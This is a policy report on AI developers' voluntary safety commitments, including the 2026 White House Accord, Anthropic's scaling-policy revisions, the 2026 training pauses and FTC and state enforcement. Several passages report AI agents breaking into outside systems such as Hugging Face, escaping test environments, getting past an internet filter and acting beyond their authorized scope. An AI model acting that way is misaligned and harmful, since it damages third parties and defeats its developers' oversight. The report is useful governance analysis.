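In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, red-team their models and protect data. These promises were closer to the 2023 White House list than to the Seoul thresholds.

At the summit India hosted in February 2026, companies pledged mainly to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These pledges may be worthwhile, but they do not limit what a company may build or release.

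### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps regardless of what other companies did. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

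An embedded evaluator could see much more than one who receives a finished model shortly before its release. She could watch a model during training, look at tests the company chose not to publish, and notice if staff had switched off a safeguard. The nuclear industry's inspectors have a similar advantage.

How much the pledges add depends on terms that the word "embedded" doesn't specify. Outsiders can't rely much on an evaluator whom the company can dismiss at will or who needs its permission to publish. To tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their word, outsiders need to know who the evaluators are, what they may see, and whom they may tell. The agreement that both companies signed at the White House later that month provides for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't require them to be embedded, so hiring an auditor under it would not by itself fulfil either pledge.

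### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though they had signed the earlier pledges in 2023 and at Seoul.

The document is two pages long, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company is to set up what the text calls four layers of controls and audits:

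- "robust" internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

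The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn these steps into law, but said they were committed to them regardless. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted on the day of the signing that the agreement raised questions about enforcement, which the text does not answer.

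Unlike the earlier texts, the Accord provides for an external auditor, but the auditor only assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls would pass if they worked as designed. Responsible Care had a similar weakness. Business Standard points out that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies with identical models could receive very different audits.

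The auditor's findings go to the board committee. According to the Accord, the four layers will give the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but no company has to publish what its auditor finds. The nuclear industry also keeps its inspections confidential, but its insurer and regulator can act on them, and the Accord has no counterpart to either.

### What the signatories did already

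Much of the Accord describes what at least some signatories were doing before they signed. As Business Standard notes, AI developers already tested and red-teamed their own models and published safety assessments. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

Some outsiders also had access to models. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the American government evaluate their new models before release. The agreements were renegotiated versions of Biden-era ones. They are hard to assess because the government had not published its framework for such reviews by 9 September. On that date Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, was among those urging Trump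 to release it.

The Accord required more new work from some companies than from others. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators two weeks earlier, so the third layer added little for them if they meant to keep that promise. A company with no outside evaluator and no board committee on safety had much more to set up.

One clause may require more of every signatory. Internal controls are supposed to "ensure" that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which the signatories were not already achieving. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

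One more such incident would breach the clause if it promises a result, but a company could suffer ten and still comply if it promises only controls aimed at that result. The wording allows both readings. Even without an agreement, the companies had strong reasons to stop such incidents, since their customers and the victims' lawyers would care about the next one. So even here the Accord may require less change than it first appears.

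The low likelihood of legislation may help explain why the text is undemanding, but the 2023 commitments are a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm offers less when a law is less likely, and Trump had pushed back on calls for new safety rules. The Biden administration, however, was openly pursuing legislation when it obtained the 2023 commitments, and they were not obviously more demanding.

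### The dates set in December

The Accord itself had no firm deadlines (The News International, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026), but a government task force supplied some. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, had 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI, and asked the president's scientific advisers for a report on the risks. On 3 December, its members met representatives of the six companies, and the White House announced several dates.

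The verbs in the table come from Reuters's report of the White House statement. "Agreed to" is Reuters's paraphrase, and the other two are quotations.

| Date | Step | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed to" |
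| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "will aim to" |

All of these dates were still in the future when the White House announced them. The companies promised the standards but said only that they would "aim" to hold the committee meeting, so a company whose committee first met in March would not clearly have broken its pledge. Some press reports omitted this distinction. The News International, for example, wrote that the companies "must" have their board committees meet by the end of January.

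The dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, when it had none. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". By January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

But most of the steps are preparations. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit. They also have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are meant to monitor. The minimum standards are internal, so each company could in principle set its own. The companies will also draw up roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks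 by the end of December, and the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum.

The December statement describes two of the September promises differently. The auditor will now "monitor model safety", which sounds broader than checking whether the company's controls work as intended. The promise about hacking is softer, because the companies now say they will announce, by 31 December, a process for controls meant to stop models from accessing systems in "unexpected" ways. A company could meet that deadline and still have another incident.

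### The three texts against the minimum list

| Item on the list | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | None |
| Action that outsiders can judge | A few, such as a bounty or a published report | Publishing a framework; staying below thresholds, if outsiders can test for them | Hiring an auditor and forming a board committee; "robust" controls are hard to judge |
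| Full scope | Only models beyond the industry's best (July) or the company's own best (September) | Frontier models, during development and after release | Frontier models, during training and deployment |
| Deadline with interim steps | None | Framework due by the next summit | None at first; two dates added in December |
| Plan and responsible person | None | Defined processes, roles and resources | Internal team and board committee |
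| Regular public reporting | A report with each significant new model in scope | Public information on progress, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets | None |
| Independent verification with access | Outside red-teamers test models, but nobody checks the promises | Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | External auditor, with unspecified access |
| Consequence for failure | None | None | None |
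| Rule against quiet weakening | None | Changes explained in public | None |

None of the texts sets a baseline or a penalty for failure. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show whether signing changed their behavior.

The later texts improve on the earlier ones only in some respects. The Accord has the clearest provision for an outside check, but it dropped the public reports promised in 2023 and the thresholds promised in Seoul. A company could keep every promise in the Accord while releasing a model that was intolerably dangerous under its own framework. Five of the six signatories had also made the Seoul commitments by May 2024, which the Accord neither cancels nor mentions.

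### Vague promises and undemanding ones

Critics often complain that the wording of these texts is weak, and sometimes they are right. Nobody can say, for example, how little research a company would have to do to break its promise to "prioritize" it. A vague promise can still change what a company does. But one company might take the promise seriously and double its research budget while another changes nothing and claims the same credit, and the wording gives no way to tell them apart.

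A clearly worded promise can still be easy to keep. Anyone can check a promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but a company that already pays outsiders to test its models would have to change very little to keep it. If reformers focus only on wording, companies can satisfy them with precise promises to do what they already do.

The Seoul promise not to deploy is the hardest to classify because each company determines its depth after signing, when it writes its own thresholds and decides how easily it can change them. Two companies that signed the same text can therefore have made promises of very different depth, and an outsider has to read every version of their frameworks to find out which company promised more.

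## How AI developers have kept and revised their promises

Outsiders can check some of these promises by reading what the companies publish. Wang and colleagues did this for the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, using 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately searched for evidence to answer each question for each company. They counted only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

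### Scores for the 2023 commitments

On average, the companies earned 53 per cent of the points. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent, and nine other companies scored between 37 and 53. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven companies at zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 per cent in one place, but that cannot be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none scored more than two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 21 per cent.) They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them received the points because they made no models of that kind.

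A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they kept the other seven promises. A company might protect its model weights well but say nothing about it, since describing its security could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that companies could often reveal more without harm. For each question about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

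A high score is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. Every company earned the point for describing what its models can do, which companies also do to sell them. All 16 earned the point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had all joined the same government-run consortium. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

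The companies' own accounts do not settle the matter either. In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done to keep each promise. Amazon (2025) replied with a general description of its safety work and did not address the promises individually. Google did, but said it was building on work it had begun in 2014, so it is hard to know how much the pledge added. As evidence that it had kept its promise to share information about risks, Google cited its signing of a second pledge, the Seoul commitments.

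Some companies kept a promise in form but left out much of its purpose. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman on the rewards for reporting flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta all offered such rewards, but not for finding ways to make a model ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman thought these schemes still arguably complied because the promise was so vague. He also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta answered that it did not test for this specifically, but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be an earlier step towards self-copying.

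### Why Frontier Model Forum members score higher

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, took the top six places. They averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41. This gap could reflect which companies joined, rather than any effect of membership on whether they keep their promises. The members build some of the most powerful models, so they already had teams that attack models and write reports on them. A company that mostly builds products on other firms' models has less to report.

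Part of the 33-point gap between the groups also comes from the scoring. One of the 30 questions is whether a company takes part in a forum that shares information about risks, and the researchers gave credit for it largely on the basis of Forum membership. That question accounts for about 3 points of the gap.

All six members also signed the White House commitments in the first round, so the effect of signing early can't be tested separately from that of membership. Inflection, the only other company in that round, scored 37 per cent, about the same as many later signatories. This might suggest that membership matters more than signing early, but Inflection is only one company.

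The Forum may still have helped, as it has published technical reports intended partly to make voluntary commitments easier to carry out. Its four founders averaged 78 per cent, while Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months later, scored 67. The gap could exist because companies learn from membership, or because the most committed companies founded the Forum. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they could not check whether members improved after joining. They suspect that the commitments fitted the first signatories' ordinary business better.

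### Safety frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because it specified a document and a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

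The other eight signatories were ten months late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu among those with no framework. IBM had only summarized its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. Forty per cent of the signatories therefore failed to keep a promise that required only a document.

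The same record contains some of the better evidence that an AI pledge changed behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. Some of them would probably have published later, or never, if they had not signed. New laws were beginning to call for similar documents at about the same time, so the pledge may not be the only cause.

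Not every published framework also includes the boldest Seoul promise, to hold back a model that the company cannot make safe enough. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework had neither kind of condition.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same number of frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

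The low scores might reflect an unfair standard, since these industries have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues therefore calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the 12 on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
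| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore have tripled its score with measures that a competitor had already promised. The gap is widest in governance, which depends least on new science. The median score for appointing an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

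Other gaps make it hard to tell when a company has broken a promise. Every framework scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk the company will accept. Many use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, or say that the company "may consider" pausing. Most say almost nothing about how the company would discover kinds of danger it had not listed. Stelling and colleagues scored the written promises, not the companies' conduct, so a careful company with a badly written framework would score poorly.

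The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades companies on a wider range of behaviour. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, it graded eight companies and gave none higher than a C+.

### Late and missing model reports

Companies have also disputed when they owe the public a safety report on a model. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, and published no safety report for about three weeks. It said the release was experimental and a report would follow when the model became generally available. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report and said none was needed because the model was not at the frontier.

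The loose wording of the 2023 commitments let OpenAI argue that GPT-4.1 fell outside the promise to publish reports. Google's excuse, which rested on what it called the release, is weaker because people were already using its model.

A report also gives little evidence of how carefully the company tested the model. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* article reporting that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

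### Changing a promise before breaking it

A company about to break a promise can often rewrite it instead and keep a clean compliance record. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes a list of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

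Loosening a rule just as it begins to constrain the company deserves more suspicion than loosening it long before it matters, when the company may simply have found a better rule. Anthropic logs its changes, so outsiders can check their timing more easily than they can for most of its competitors. In the table, a threshold is a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | What was happening at the time |
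|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It extended the interval between tests of its models from three months to six | It had just finished a round of tests three days late |
| May 2025 | It excluded more kinds of dishonest employee from the thieves its security had to stop | It had to meet that security standard for the first time that month |
| February 2026 | It removed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher and kept a higher one | Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the lower one |

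Anthropic (2026) gives reasons for some of these changes in its log. For example, it says that more time would prevent rushed tests. It also judged that its lapses in 2024 had posed minimal risk. Each change may have been sensible, but a company that is allowed to change its own thresholds will often find a good reason to do so when it gets close to one.

Some revisions add oversight instead of weakening a promise. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint members of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

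### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

The most disputed revision was to the boldest promise in any of these frameworks, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The first version had been more direct, stating that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

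Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, divides the company's earlier promises into two groups. Some are plans the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding ones, including security strong enough to stop most government hackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

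Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. If it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The tests were also less clear than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and some protections it had once expected to need could be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have defined those protections loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

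Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced a pause. This is a serious objection to any pledge under which a company assesses itself and faces consequences for a bad result. But it is an argument for outside assessment, and it doesn't by itself justify removing the consequences.

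Williams and Freund explain that a footnote to the old promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent protections. Few readers seem to have given the footnote much weight. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause even if its competitors did not, and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that when he questioned whether Anthropic was keeping its other promises, employees had told him directly, more than a dozen times, that it had made this commitment.

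If this is accurate, the company had won trust for a stronger promise than it had written, and its credibility suffered two and a half years later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the new position as a promise not to release potentially unsafe models unless someone else does it first. He reported that some people now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

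Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options once safeguards fell behind: pause and lose ground, use the footnote and argue that its models added little risk, or admit in advance that it would not pause alone. They preferred the third. They had always doubted that the company would pause, so in their view it gave up less than its critics believed. But they worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the market gives the rest of the industry a reason to follow.

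Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It says these goals are not "hard commitments". But it also says that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because the company cannot reach it, and that it will keep old versions online. This is close to the minimum list's rule against quiet weakening.

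The roadmap's early record is better than one might expect from a list of non-binding goals. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it succeeded on 6 October. This result is more informative than a kept promise to "prioritize" research because the goal was specific and the company had said beforehand that it might fail. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and most of its reports on its models do not require outside review.

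### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's argument raises the question of whether a company should promise restraint only if others show it too. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each have a model that may be dangerous. If both hold back, each makes 3 billion dollars from safer products. If both release, each makes only 1 billion, because accidents frighten customers away. If only one releases, it makes 4 billion and the other loses 3 billion. Breaking a promise costs a company 2 billion in lost trust. The table shows A's result in billions of dollars.

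| What A does | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | −3 |
| Releases, after promising to hold back whatever B does | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Releases, after promising to hold back only if B does | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 |

If B holds back, A does best to keep either promise. If B releases, A loses 3 billion by holding back but only 1 billion by breaking an unconditional promise, so A will break it. Anyone who expects B to release should therefore not believe A's unconditional promise. The conditional promise is more credible because A never loses more by keeping it than by breaking it.

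Suppose both companies make the conditional promise. If each sees the other holding back, neither gains by releasing. But if each expects the other to release, both release, and neither has broken its promise because each can point to the other's release.

The unconditional promise also has an advantage if A must decide before it knows what B will do. Breaking it costs A 2 billion whatever B does, so A holds back if it thinks B is at least 67 per cent likely to hold back. With the conditional promise, B's release would excuse A, so A needs to be 80 per cent sure that B will hold back. If breaking a promise cost more than 4 billion, A would keep the unconditional promise even if B released.

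A conditional promise works best among a few companies that can inspect one another. With more rivals, the condition is less likely to be met. If a company has five competitors and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five will is only 59 per cent.

The wording of the condition matters too. The first version of Anthropic's policy made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the American government to regulate.

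OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement is a useful check, but OpenAI still decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, and it may know little about them.

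Meta's condition is harder to notice because it is part of the threshold. In a passage quoted by METR, Meta says it considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model no longer provides it uniquely, so the threshold becomes harder to reach even though its wording hasn't changed. OpenAI avoids this problem in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that new releases cannot change.

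Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if each judges its models' risk relative to competitors' models. Suppose each company allows its next model to score up to 5 points higher on a risk scale than the riskiest model on the market. If the riskiest model scores 20, three releases could raise the highest score to 35 without any company breaking its own rule.

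Under the old footnote in Anthropic's policy, the company would begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules give similar results when everyone's safeguards are visible, but when they aren't, Anthropic stays where it started, so the new rule is likely to mean less protection. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor whose safeguards work better, if it can do so at a similar cost. This could raise standards, but only after a competitor has adopted better safeguards.

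### The pauses of 2026

In the months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, the two leading developers held back very valuable work. In July, OpenAI found that its agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Axios, OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, on hold until 28 August.

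In September, Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had gotten past an internet filter and that OpenAI was pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

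An earlier promise probably explains part of OpenAI's restraint. As METR notes, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and Reuters reported that it had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. The framework required this, and complying was hard at the time. OpenAI began to release Astra less than a month later, with limits on its hacking abilities, so keeping the promise only delayed the product.

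Incidents explain the other pauses better than pledges do. Most came within weeks of a break-in or an escape, and a company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has good reasons to stop regardless of any pledge, since it could face lawsuits, lose customers and attract investigators. In September a US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. Anthropic's summer pause is especially hard to credit to a promise, because the company had withdrawn the relevant promise in February and in April had added only that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

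The last case is different because no incident preceded it. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mathur (2026), in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, lay behind the decision. The company wanted better protection for its weights and closer alignment of the model with human values, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. (In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Eadicicco describes the decision as a pause in releasing new advanced models, but other reports agree that it concerned pre-training.)

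A delay of at least six weeks is a significant sacrifice in this industry. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also acted without waiting for its competitors, although it had argued in February that it could not commit to pausing alone. The two positions are compatible, because a short delay whose length Anthropic controls is much less dangerous to it than an open-ended pause. But the delay suggests that the company could have promised more than it did, such as a fixed period of extra safety work before each new generation of models.

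Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy may have played some part in the decision. Eleven days before the announcement, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The company may then have had to meet stricter security goals, but Mathur's report describes a higher standard that the company chose to set itself.

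Pressure and self-interest could also have contributed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) describes the delay as Anthropic's first major announcement since it sold shares to the public, and cites a *Financial Times* report that the shares were up 8 per cent. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, although other news may have moved the price. If caution reassures shareholders and customers, that benefit offsets part of what a company loses during the weeks of delay.

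In October, the critic Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's retreats from its commitments, including version 3.0 of its policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei answered by listing costly choices, such as delaying a powerful model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

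Anthropic and OpenAI have given up weeks of work, which is evidence that they will do so again, whatever their motives were. It is weaker evidence that they will keep their pledges, because a company that stops for its own reasons can resume whenever it chooses. Anthropic has said that it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and Anthropic itself will judge that progress.

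## How law can give force to AI developers' promises

No law required Anthropic to delay its next model, but a company that breaks a voluntary pledge can still be taken to court. It may have misled customers about what it was doing, or a separate law may require it to follow its published safety framework.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

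Suppose an AI developer advertises that an outside auditor checks every model before release, and a bank chooses its product for that reason. If there is no auditor, the FTC has a strong case that the advertisement was deceptive. If the developer had promised only to "prioritize" safety research, the FTC would struggle to show that the claim was false, however little the developer spent on that research.

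Deception law is harder still to apply to promises about the future, because a company that sincerely promises to hold back dangerous models and later changes its mind did not lie when it made the promise. The FTC would probably have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it went on advertising the promise after it had stopped keeping it. Deception law therefore works much better against companies that break a promise secretly than against those that withdraw it openly. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was withdrawing its pledge to pause, so customers who signed up after that could not easily claim that the old pledge had misled them.

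Materiality could also be a problem. The FTC presumes that express claims in advertising matter to customers, but a technical policy on biological weapons is not obviously advertising. A customer who uses a chatbot to draft emails may never have heard of the policy.

The penalty for a first offence is often light. The FTC can order a company to stop deceiving people, and it can seek civil penalties (about $53,000 per violation in 2025) if the company violates the order. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, it has had to use a slower procedure to recover customers' money. Facebook, for example, paid no fine in 2011 when it settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

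The FTC is now investigating AI developers under this law. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, it had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and it is likely to look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. In October, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which the FTC confirmed to CBS News. The subpoenas cover marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC would need both to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The subpoenas do not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

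The inquiry also matters for the White House Accord, because the Accord has no penalties of its own. In the weeks before the signing, Trump and people close to his administration had said the FTC and the Justice Department could enforce existing laws against AI companies without new regulations. Section 5 could apply if a signatory falsely told customers that it had hired an external auditor, but it would be of little use against a signatory that hired a lenient auditor.

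### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

States have their own deception laws, and some have already sued. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, and states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests.

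OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

California claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants 2,500 dollars from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the misconduct, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. The fine depends on what the court counts as one violation. With two defendants, it would be 50,000 dollars if the court counted ten misleading statements, but 5 billion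 dollars if it counted a million misled customers. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether deception law can enforce an AI developer's safety promises. Other cases concern the product itself. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June over ChatGPT's dangers to its users, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By November, at least eight states had filed suits over the same dangers.

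### Laws that make a company follow its own framework

A company can avoid deception claims by saying nothing about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, removes this option for the largest developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements are for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside testers and protects its model weights. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously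 injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

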